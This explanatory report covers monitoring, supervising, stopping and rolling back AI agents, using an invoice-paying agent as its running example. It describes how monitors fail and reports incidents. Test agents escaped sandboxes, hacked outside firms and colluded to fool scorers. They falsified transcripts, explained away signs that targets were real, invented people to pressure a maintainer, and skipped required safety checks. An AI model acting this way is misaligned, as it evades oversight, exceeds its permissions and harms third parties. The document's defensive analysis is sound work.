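Action classifiers and reasoning monitors can each catch some of what the other misses. Anthropic points out that a classifier can still block a harmful action if the agent hides its reasons, while a reasoning monitor may detect a bad motive behind an action that looks harmless. Neither would detect a forged invoice that had completely fooled the agent, unless the monitor examined the invoice itself.

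### Reading activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe learns from labelled examples which of these numbers tend to be high or low before a certain behaviour. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Probes take little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. But the company needs access to the model's internals, which it usually doesn't have if it rents the model from a developer.

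Examples of serious misbehaviour are scarce. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that probes trained on one to ten bad examples generally worked better when paired with many good examples than with equally few. Probes on larger models needed fewer bad examples. The approach assumes that an agent with bad intentions represents its situation and goals internally in a consistent, detectable way.

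Researchers often summarise a probe's quality by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when false alarms must be kept low. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), monitors that combined activations with the visible text reached an AUROC of 96% for recognising high-stakes requests and 94% for predicting refusals. With thresholds chosen to limit false alarms to 5%, they caught 64% of the high-stakes requests and 72% of the refusals.

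A probe did worse in a test with agents, where it had to predict whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, would carry out an injected instruction. It ranked the attempts well, with an AUROC of 92%, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the model obeyed. Thresholds meant to produce 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on new cases. The sample was slightly smaller than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, and a larger model might give different results. Still, the test shows why a high AUROC alone does not justify letting a probe block payments.

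Gao also explains why a probe can't reveal more than the model's input contains. The model computes its activations from that input, so if nothing in the invoice or the supplier's file points to a forgery, the activations can't either. A probe might, however, detect that the model has registered something suspicious and not mentioned it, which is close to what rule 6 is about.

### Why most alarms are false

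Consider a monitor that reviews 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. It catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless ones:

- Harmful actions caught: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 0.005 × 999,990 ≈ 5,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 5,009.5 ≈ 0.19%, or roughly 1 in 500

The monitor's error rates are low, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1. Felicia and colleagues calculated how the proportion of harmful runs affects the reliability of their language model's alarms. If 8.1% of runs were harmful, as in their larger test set, about 60% of alarms would be real. If only one run in 100,000 were harmful, about 1 in 5,900 alarms would be real.

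Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is a poor guide for the same reason. SiliconANGLE's *Capsule Security fine-tunes Nvidia Nemotron models to stop rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a commercial monitor whose maker reports 98% accuracy on *StepShield*. In the example above, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate.

False alarms accumulate over the actions in a task, just as a judge's misses accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose processing a genuine invoice takes 20 tool calls and the errors are independent. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% per action gives about a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm during the task, and a rate of 5% gives a 64% chance. A company should ask for the false-alarm rate per task as well as per action.

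Measuring such low rates takes a lot of data. By Gao's formula, a company needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5%, and at least 598 for a limit of 0.5%. One of Gao's tests had only 23 cases, so the method set no threshold.

The calculation assumes that the monitor receives all one million actions. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an October report from the evaluation group METR, described gaps in how OpenAI had monitored its internal agents up to July. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, which METR has not evaluated (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, 2026).

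### Monitors in stages

A company can reduce false alarms by having a monitor that uses little compute screen every action and a more careful one re-examine whatever it flags. Claude Code's classifier does this in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second reads the same material but reasons before deciding.

In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct ones.

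If a second stage did equally well on the 5,000 false alarms above, it would leave about 235 of them and keep 8.4 of the 9.5 real alarms. Roughly 1 alarm in 29 would be real, instead of 1 in 500. This estimate is probably optimistic, because Anthropic tuned its first stage to be overcautious, and false alarms from a more selective first stage would be harder to rule out.

How well a staged monitor works depends heavily on the order of its stages and what each can decide. In *StepShield*'s two-stage monitor, the text patterns could flag or clear an action on their own when their confidence was high. Many of their mistakes therefore never reached the language model, and the combination did much worse than the model alone. A weak first stage should clear only actions that are very likely harmless and send the rest to the next stage.

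A second reviewer that can only veto approved actions has the opposite effect. Jing and colleagues tried this on 1,215 access requests. The reviewer corrected the first model's only wrong approval but also rejected 171 lawful requests.

Later monitoring stages help most when they have new information, because Ray's result shows that judges can't do better than the best use of the information they share. For a suspicious invoice, checking the purchase order or the supplier's payment history, or calling the supplier's known phone number, would add more than rereading the same PDF.

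### Scores should only reduce authority

If a monitor's score is high, the company's gateway could safely require approval for every payment or suspend the agent. But a low score would not make it safe for the gateway to raise the agent's daily limit to €50,000.

Suppose an attacker fools the monitor completely. If scores can only reduce the agent's authority, the gateway still enforces rule 2, so the attacker can take at most €20,000 a day without approval. If a low score raises the limit, the attacker can take another €30,000 a day. The monitor would then be a new target, and an easier one than the gateway's arithmetic. In Ray's experiment, a short note claiming an administrator's approval made most judges miss far more violations, which shows how little effort such an attack can take.

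In set notation, if P is the set of actions that the fixed policy allows and M is the set that the monitor accepts, the gateway should allow only actions in both, P ∩ M. That intersection never includes an action outside P, however bad the monitor is.

Auto mode is a partial exception, because its classifier approves actions that would otherwise need a person's consent. This is defensible for routine coding, where most people approve nearly every prompt anyway. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and auto mode now has "hard denies", actions that the classifier is designed never to approve. The invoice company should likewise leave the approval of payments above €5,000 to the finance officer. A monitor may send the officer more payments to review, but it should not approve any on the officer's behalf.

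A monitor that can only reduce an agent's authority can still do damage by blocking legitimate work. An attacker might send invoices designed to trigger alarms, so that the company stops paying its real suppliers or switches the monitor off. The company therefore needs a limit on false alarms as well as on misses.

### Can intent be proved?

Cryptography can prove who signed a message and which program ran, but that doesn't establish what an agent intended. Otsuka and colleagues call it a category error to assume that a cryptographically correct action also has the right meaning. If a forged invoice hijacks an agent, a trusted execution environment will still run the agent faithfully, and a zero-knowledge proof will correctly show that the agent had permission to pay.

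Two methods come closer to detecting an agent's intent. Agent behavioural contracts attach a list of required and forbidden behaviours to an agent's identity and check the agent against it as it runs. An agent that pursued the wrong goal without violating the list would still pass. The SVIP protocol uses a model's internal states to verify that a particular model produced an answer, but it does not show whether injected text influenced those states.

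Otsuka and colleagues nevertheless recommend research on extending both methods to cover intent. They leave open whether intent can ever be proved or whether human oversight has to replace formal verification here.

Whether a monitor can tell what an agent intends probably depends on what "intends" means. A signed token for a single payment, as in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, proves what the company authorised, though whoever approved it may have left something out. If the agent writes its plan in advance, as in CaMeL, software can check whether its actions match the plan.

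The goal that best explains an agent's behaviour, by contrast, has to be inferred from evidence. As with the attested fraud detector, the company could prove that an approved probe gave a score of 0.02, but not that this score means the agent is honest. Whether it does depends on how well the probe performed on past cases and whether this case resembles them. Nobody has shown how to avoid this inference, so proving this kind of intent is graded "no known method". For rule 6, the company can only choose an error rate it can tolerate and send the doubtful invoices to a person.

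## How can people supervise, stop and reverse an agent's actions?

A finance officer can approve a payment before it leaves, watch the agent work and interrupt it, or review its payments afterwards.

| | Approval before | Live observation | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can prevent | The action itself | The rest of the task | A repeat, and losses the company can still recover |
| Delay | The agent waits for an answer | None until someone interrupts | None |
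| Main weakness | People stop reading the requests | Agents act faster than people can follow | The money may be gone |
| Use for the invoice agent | Payments that take a supplier above €5,000 | The first days of a new version | A weekly check of a random sample |

Rule 2 requires an officer to approve large payments, and the officer's decision depends on the information in the request. If the agent writes the request, a hijacked agent can describe a forged invoice as "monthly payment, matches the order". The gateway should instead use company records to fill in the amount, the account number, the date that account last changed and the supplier's total for the day. It should also tie the approval to that exact payment, so that the agent can't change the account afterwards. If nobody answers a request by the end of the day, the gateway should cancel it.

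### Fifty-two reviewers for a thousand agents

Rule 2 might produce a handful of requests a day. But suppose a larger company runs 1,000 agents, each of which asks for approval 50 times a day, and a decision takes 30 seconds:

- Requests: 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 a day
- Review time: 50,000 × 30 seconds ≈ 417 hours
- Staff: 417 ÷ 8 ≈ 52 people, working eight hours without a break

Thirty seconds is barely enough to compare an invoice with an order. At two minutes per decision, the company would need about 208 people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents outpace their reviewers, and warns that this can begin long before anyone notices a failure.

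### How people answer approval requests

Most companies leave approval to whoever is using the agent rather than hiring reviewers. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. An Anthropic experiment with planted dangerous commands gives stronger evidence. Paid testers caught far fewer of the commands than a classifier did, and their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

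The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the classifier that did better. Still, the testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053.

Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

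Experience changes how people supervise agents. The technology news site The Decoder reported in February on an Anthropic study of Claude Code users. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. Some of them had probably switched to supervising by watching the agent work and stepping in, instead of approving each step.

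Evidence from code review is less reassuring. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to open-source software. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents were also improving, and the study did not measure the code's quality, so part of the rise may be justified.

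Over several years, reviewers may also lose the skill they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator has for when it fails. A finance officer who no longer processes invoices may forget what a suspicious one looks like. The paper recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them regular practice at the underlying job. The company could also add a few forged test invoices to the queue each month and count how many its officers catch.

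### When more approvals make a system less safe

If reviewers tire, sending them more requests can let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a capacity of C requests and then gets worse. The chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ requests is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

In the model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests but only 60% at the 45th. Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

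An attacker can exploit this by having the agent take many harmless actions before a malicious one. In the model, a system that sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer lets the malicious one through about 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A system that sends 26% still catches it, because the reviewer has seen only 13 requests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks of this kind on real reviewers.

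Turan's results come from a simulation and follow from its assumption that reviewers tire. The decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with that assumption, although they missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh.

Under Rule 2, once a supplier has received €5,000 in a day, every further payment to it needs approval, even one of €3. A fraudster could exploit this by sending dozens of tiny invoices and hiding a large one among them. The gateway could prevent this by combining all of a supplier's remaining invoices into one request that shows the total.

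### Narrow permissions in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

The main alternative to constant approval is to give the agent permissions so narrow and short-lived that most mistakes can do little damage. Microsoft explains how it did this in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, an August 2026 article by the engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal. Azure SRE Agent investigates failures in cloud services and can change the machines involved. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running.)

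Several early mistakes, none involving an attacker, led Microsoft to redesign the system. When its access token for GitHub expired during a test, the agent worked out the login procedure from its own source code, persuaded a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens. When it had no tool for reading a screenshot, it uploaded the test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.

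The redesigned agent runs its code in a micro virtual machine that can reach only approved addresses. As in OpenShell, its tools get only stand-ins for the real credentials. Microsoft's stand-ins are narrower, since each works for one tool call, one destination and one operation, then expires. An agent given a stand-in to upload a change to one code repository can't use it for another repository or a second upload.

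This makes stolen credentials nearly useless, but it doesn't prevent an agent from taking a permitted action that is unwise. In another early incident, the agent was supposed to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine and releasing its computing resources. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent recalled an earlier case in which the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. It was authorized to do so, and narrower credentials would not have stopped it.

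Microsoft therefore still requires a person to approve every change to production systems. The agent can read without approval but can't delete anything. Microsoft wants to replace many of these approvals with a separate risk check that considers the operation, its target and whether the evidence is current, but it describes this as the least settled part of the design. Microsoft also recently found that the agent could perform a blocked action through another channel. Azure SRE Agent is good evidence for narrow credentials, but it doesn't yet show that a company can safely drop most approvals.

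### Which decisions should go to a person

Microsoft thinks a person should review irreversible actions with serious consequences. In a submission to the US government, quoted in the *Singapore Consensus*, it argued that people should see only high-impact or uncertain cases. If the company with 1,000 agents sent one request in 50 to a person, its reviewers would have 1,000 decisions to make a day. At five minutes each, that would take ten or eleven people.

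People also seem to engage more with larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Simon Willison, the programmer whose idea CaMeL builds on, agrees that constant confirmation doesn't work, but points out that Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands. That rate may be acceptable for a file with a backup but would be too high for a €15,000 payment.

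Fixed limits can handle the invoice agent's routine payments, and the officer should review the large ones. Forged invoices usually name a new account, and under Rule 2 a payment of €4,900 to that account would need no approval. The company should therefore also require approval for the first payment to any new or changed account. Because the company eventually learns which invoices were forged, it can compare how many the officers and the monitor each caught and adjust their roles, as Turan recommends for fraud.

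### Stopping an agent

Suppose the officer notices at 10:05 that the agent is paying forged invoices. Telling it to stop may not work, because a hijacked agent may ignore the message. An agent may also obey an impostor. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Signed stop requests, which *ShutdownMod* (2026) uses to test whether agents comply, would prevent such impersonation. But *The Law of Stop* concludes that controls the agent cannot alter or bypass must enforce the stop itself.

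An emergency stop therefore involves several steps outside the agent:

1. **Block new actions.** The payment gateway refuses all further orders from this agent and cancels any that are waiting for approval. Otherwise, a colleague might approve one the next morning.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The authorisation server stops issuing tokens to the agent and tells other services to reject the existing ones.
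3. **Halt the process.** The runtime freezes the agent, which preserves its memory for investigators, or ends it. Scripts and scheduled jobs that the agent has started must stop too.
4. **Stop the sub-agents.** The company does the same for every agent to which this one has passed work.
5. **Settle unfinished work.** Someone finds out which actions went through.

Skipping a step can leave the agent partly active. A frozen agent's token still works for anyone who has copied it, and an agent without a token can still change files in its sandbox. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that restarting an OpenShell sandbox invalidates its old credentials, and that deleting the sandbox prevents a frozen agent from resuming. NVIDIA says, as Pogorelec reported, that a ServiceNow product can revoke an agent's access across software and hardware within seconds. For payments, the limits in rule 2 matter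 more than the speed of revocation, because the agent could not pay out more than €20,000 that day even if revocation took ten minutes.

A company can revoke the credentials of all an agent's sub-agents by cancelling the agent's own credential, if theirs derive from it. This works only if every service checks the whole chain of credentials. Services run by other companies often can't, so the company running the agent would have to contact them.

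Revoking a session also leaves the agent's registration in place. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a compromised agent may therefore keep its trust relationships, and recommends deleting its identity. After a false alarm, revocation is enough, because the company will want to restart the agent.

The least obvious problem with stopping an agent is unfinished work. Suppose the gateway sent an order for €3,200 to the bank one second before the stop, and the bank's answer never arrived. If the restarted agent treats the payment as failed, it may pay twice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, lists such duplicates among the failures that can follow a restart. The standard remedy is to give each order a permanent number. If the bank receives the same number again, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The number has to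 come from the gateway's records, because a restarted agent might generate a new one.

### Why a sudden stop can be dangerous

Stopping an agent that controls physical equipment can cause physical harm, unlike stopping one that processes invoices. A drone may fall on someone if its control signal is cut, a robot arm may drop what it is holding if it loses power, and a chemical reactor may overheat if its cooling pump stops.

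Engineers therefore define a safe state for each machine and a way to reach it. The drone might land at the nearest clear spot, and the arm might lower its load before it switches off. A simple controller separate from the agent has to do this, since the agent may be the part that has failed. The safe state can also depend on the situation. A self-driving car can usually stop at the side of the road, but not in a tunnel or on a railway crossing. An emergency stop should cut off the agent's commands immediately but keep the machine powered and under basic control.

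### Undoing what an agent has done

After stopping the agent, the company will want to reverse the damage. *Task-State Governance* (2026) divides actions into reversible ones, which leave no trace when someone undoes them, compensatable ones, whose effects a further action can counterbalance, and irreversible ones. Paying an invoice involves all of these:

| Step | Kind | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
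| Mark the invoice "in payment" | Reversible | Mark it "open" |
| Reserve the amount in the day's total | Reversible | Release it |
| Send the payment order | Irreversible once the payment settles | Cancel it before then; afterwards, ask for the money back |
| Email the supplier that the money is coming | Compensatable | Send a correction |

In 1987, database engineers developed a method for such sequences called a saga. Each step has a compensating action prepared in advance. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, if the bank rejects the order, the gateway releases the reserved amount and then reopens the invoice. The payment comes after the steps that are easy to reverse, so most errors appear before any money moves.

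Sagas are widely used in ordinary software, but agents choose their own steps and may take one for which nobody has prepared a compensating action. Some systems ask the model how to undo its actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that the model may then supply the wrong details, such as the wrong booking number for a cancellation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying every action when the company writes its policy, and requiring explicit authorisation for actions that cannot be compensated. It identifies rollback as the area where current production systems fall furthest short of its design. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, so general rollback for agents is still at the prototype stage.

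Because no software can force a criminal to return a settled payment, it helps if the company delays the moment when a payment becomes irreversible. If the gateway collects the day's orders and sends them at 17:00, an officer who discovers a forged one at 16:00 can still cancel it, which an instant transfer would not allow. Most suppliers won't notice a delay of a few hours.

### Logs that reveal tampering

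To reverse the right payments, the company has to know what happened. An intruder or a dishonest employee might edit the records to hide a payment. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this, but it makes the change detectable. Each entry includes a hash computed from its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 200 from €9,000 to €900, its hash no longer matches, and neither does the link to entry 201. An intruder who controls the log could recompute every hash from there on. The company should therefore send the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor, every few minutes. A recomputed chain then won't match the auditor's copy. Without such copies, an intruder could also delete the most recent entries unnoticed.

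The method can't ensure that an entry is true or reveal an action that nobody recorded. The gateway should therefore write each log entry itself, before it sends the payment.

Microsoft asks whether a platform can identify the following for every consequential action, and the answers would make a good log entry:

- who asked for it, and whose authority it used;
- what the agent did, and what it affected;
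- what data the action carried;
- what evidence supported it.

For a payment, the company should also log the policy version, the gateway's decision, the name of anyone who approved it and the bank's response. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. If the company later learns that someone falsified a supplier's account on 3 March, it can then find every payment that relied on that change. The log should refer to sensitive data without copying it. Microsoft describes an investigation in which Azure SRE Agent came across a customer's password, repeated it in its report and stored it in its memory with a reminder not to use it.

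### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will make some of this supervision compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
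- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used, but it does not require a person to approve every action. The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

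These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act to postpone them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into the regulated products it covers, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline from October. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and most were still in development in October.

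The invoice agent probably falls outside Article 14. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists recruitment, exam scoring and credit decisions about individuals among the high-risk uses, but not supplier payments. If the same company used an agent to sort job applications, it would need to comply with Article 14 by December 2027. Telling reviewers about automation bias would probably not be enough, because people who know about the bias can still tire after 50 requests.

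## What have real incidents shown about these controls?

In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked real organisations. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

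The OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases all happened during cybersecurity tests. The testers told agents to break into practice systems and switched off the filters that normally block such work, because they wanted to measure what the models could do without those filters.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw. Each agent worked in its own container and was not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with the other agents. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them download it from an internal package server.

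According to OpenAI's August analysis, agents began using previously unknown flaws in that server's software on 8 July to reach the internet. They then found credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had left exposed on the web. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

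One agent had also taken control of the virtual machine running its container. OpenAI's network controls still blocked it from connecting directly to the internet, so it went through the package server. As in the Gemini CLI experiment, the agent got around a working control by using a path the control didn't cover.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the package server as a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

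Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents misusing the package server. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

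The server crashed on 4 July, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator rights on it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the agents' shared credential and restricted the requests they could make. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The monitoring had worked in June, but the people who received the alarm underestimated how serious it was.

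Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, after a separate alarm led its investigators to Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

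Ending an agent's run is not enough if later agents can find what it left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, but the attempts are another reason for the invoice company's gateway to write its own log.

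OpenAI has since removed the package server from this research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network restrictions. It is also extending its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule would probably have stopped the June run.

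### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. In each one, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by an outside company had left the internet open, so Claude didn't have to break out of anything.

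| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not analysed this in depth by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
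| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Nobody noticed these incidents at the time, including the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January but was discovered only in August, when Anthropic was collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe.

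In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up, because Claude seemed to believe the prompt. In September, it revised this view, concluding that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish their tasks. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

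Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. Monitors that read the agent's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Auto mode's classifier is designed to avoid this error. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after it knew what to look for.

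Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. One of the new monitors now blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to:

- block internet access by default, and verify this before every test;
- confirm that the task can be solved;
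- tell the model what it must not do, instead of making claims about its surroundings.

The last request addresses a mistake in the original prompts, which told the models "You have no internet access." This was false, and it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as fictional. The instruction "Do not access the internet" would have remained clear even after the configuration failed.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

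No boundary failed in the 122 runs that AISI's *Incident Report* describes, in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's own systems, and none of them tried to break out.

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

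The activity began on 25 July and continued until 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It had no dedicated real-time monitor for the test, and is now introducing one that can block actions outside the task. AISI will also require a specific justification before it gives agents internet access, and is building finer network controls for its cybersecurity tests.

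### Permissions wider than the task

A stronger sandbox might have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but it would have made no difference at AISI. AISI's agents needed permission to download tools, and the same permission let them create accounts, send messages and publish code.

The invoice company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it gives the agent a web browser to look up exchange rates, and the agent can't find the purchase order for an invoice. The agent could use the browser to contact the supplier's staff while posing as the finance officer. It would still be inside the sandbox, and every connection would comply with the policy. Replacing the browser with a tool that returns only exchange rates would prevent this.

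AISI could similarly have let its agents download packages from an internal server, but OpenAI's agents escaped through a server of this kind. Narrower access prevents many harmful actions, but the services an agent can still reach have to withstand its attacks. For rule 1, the company should therefore protect its payment gateway and mail server as carefully as the sandbox. It should install security updates promptly and limit which outside addresses each server can contact.

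Impossible or faulty tasks contributed to all three sets of incidents. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when their tasks were harder and they worked longer. At AISI, an error in the prompt led some agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within its intended scope.

A company can't ensure that every invoice has a matching order, but it can give the agent an easy way to hand unmatched invoices to a person. This would probably make the agent less likely to look for a way around the rules. It might still do so, since some of AISI's agents exceeded their task even when they had the information needed to solve it properly.

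### Could NVIDIA's platform have stopped the breach?

When NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, it said that the tools would have stopped the Hugging Face hack (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia releases AI safety software*, Reuters). TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026) reports a more careful claim from NVIDIA executive Justin Boitano, who told reporters that the platform could have stopped the breach if AI developers had used it during early tests of their models.

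Several controls in OpenShell and Sentry would have applied:

| Control | What it could have done | Why it might not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell's list of allowed servers | Blocked every connection except those to the package server | Agents escaped through the package server |
| OpenShell's rules for each type of request | Allowed downloads from the package server and little else | OpenAI had already restricted requests before tests resumed, and agents found another way |
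| Credentials kept outside the sandbox | Stopped agents from copying the package server's credential | Agents found Hugging Face credentials on the public web |
| Sentry's monitoring and isolation | Cut off an agent soon after detecting suspicious behaviour | In a hacking test, agents that follow the rules also behave like attackers |

NVIDIA's claim is most plausible for automatic isolation. OpenAI's staff received an alarm on 27 June and let the run continue. Sentry could have isolated the agents without a human decision, but it would have needed to distinguish a permitted attack on a practice system from a forbidden attack on the package server. If it couldn't, OpenAI would have had to choose between constant interruptions and a mode that only records alarms.

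Strictly limiting which outside addresses the package server could contact might have helped more than any restriction on the agents' containers. NVIDIA's hardware can enforce such a limit, but an ordinary firewall can too.

TechSpot mentions no reconstruction of the attack that would support Boitano's statement, and no independent test of the statement seems to have appeared by early December. NVIDIA has an interest in the claim because it sells the hardware that Sentry needs and, after the breach, agreed to buy Hugging Face. The platform could have made the attack harder, but no one has proven that it would have stopped 700 cooperating agents.

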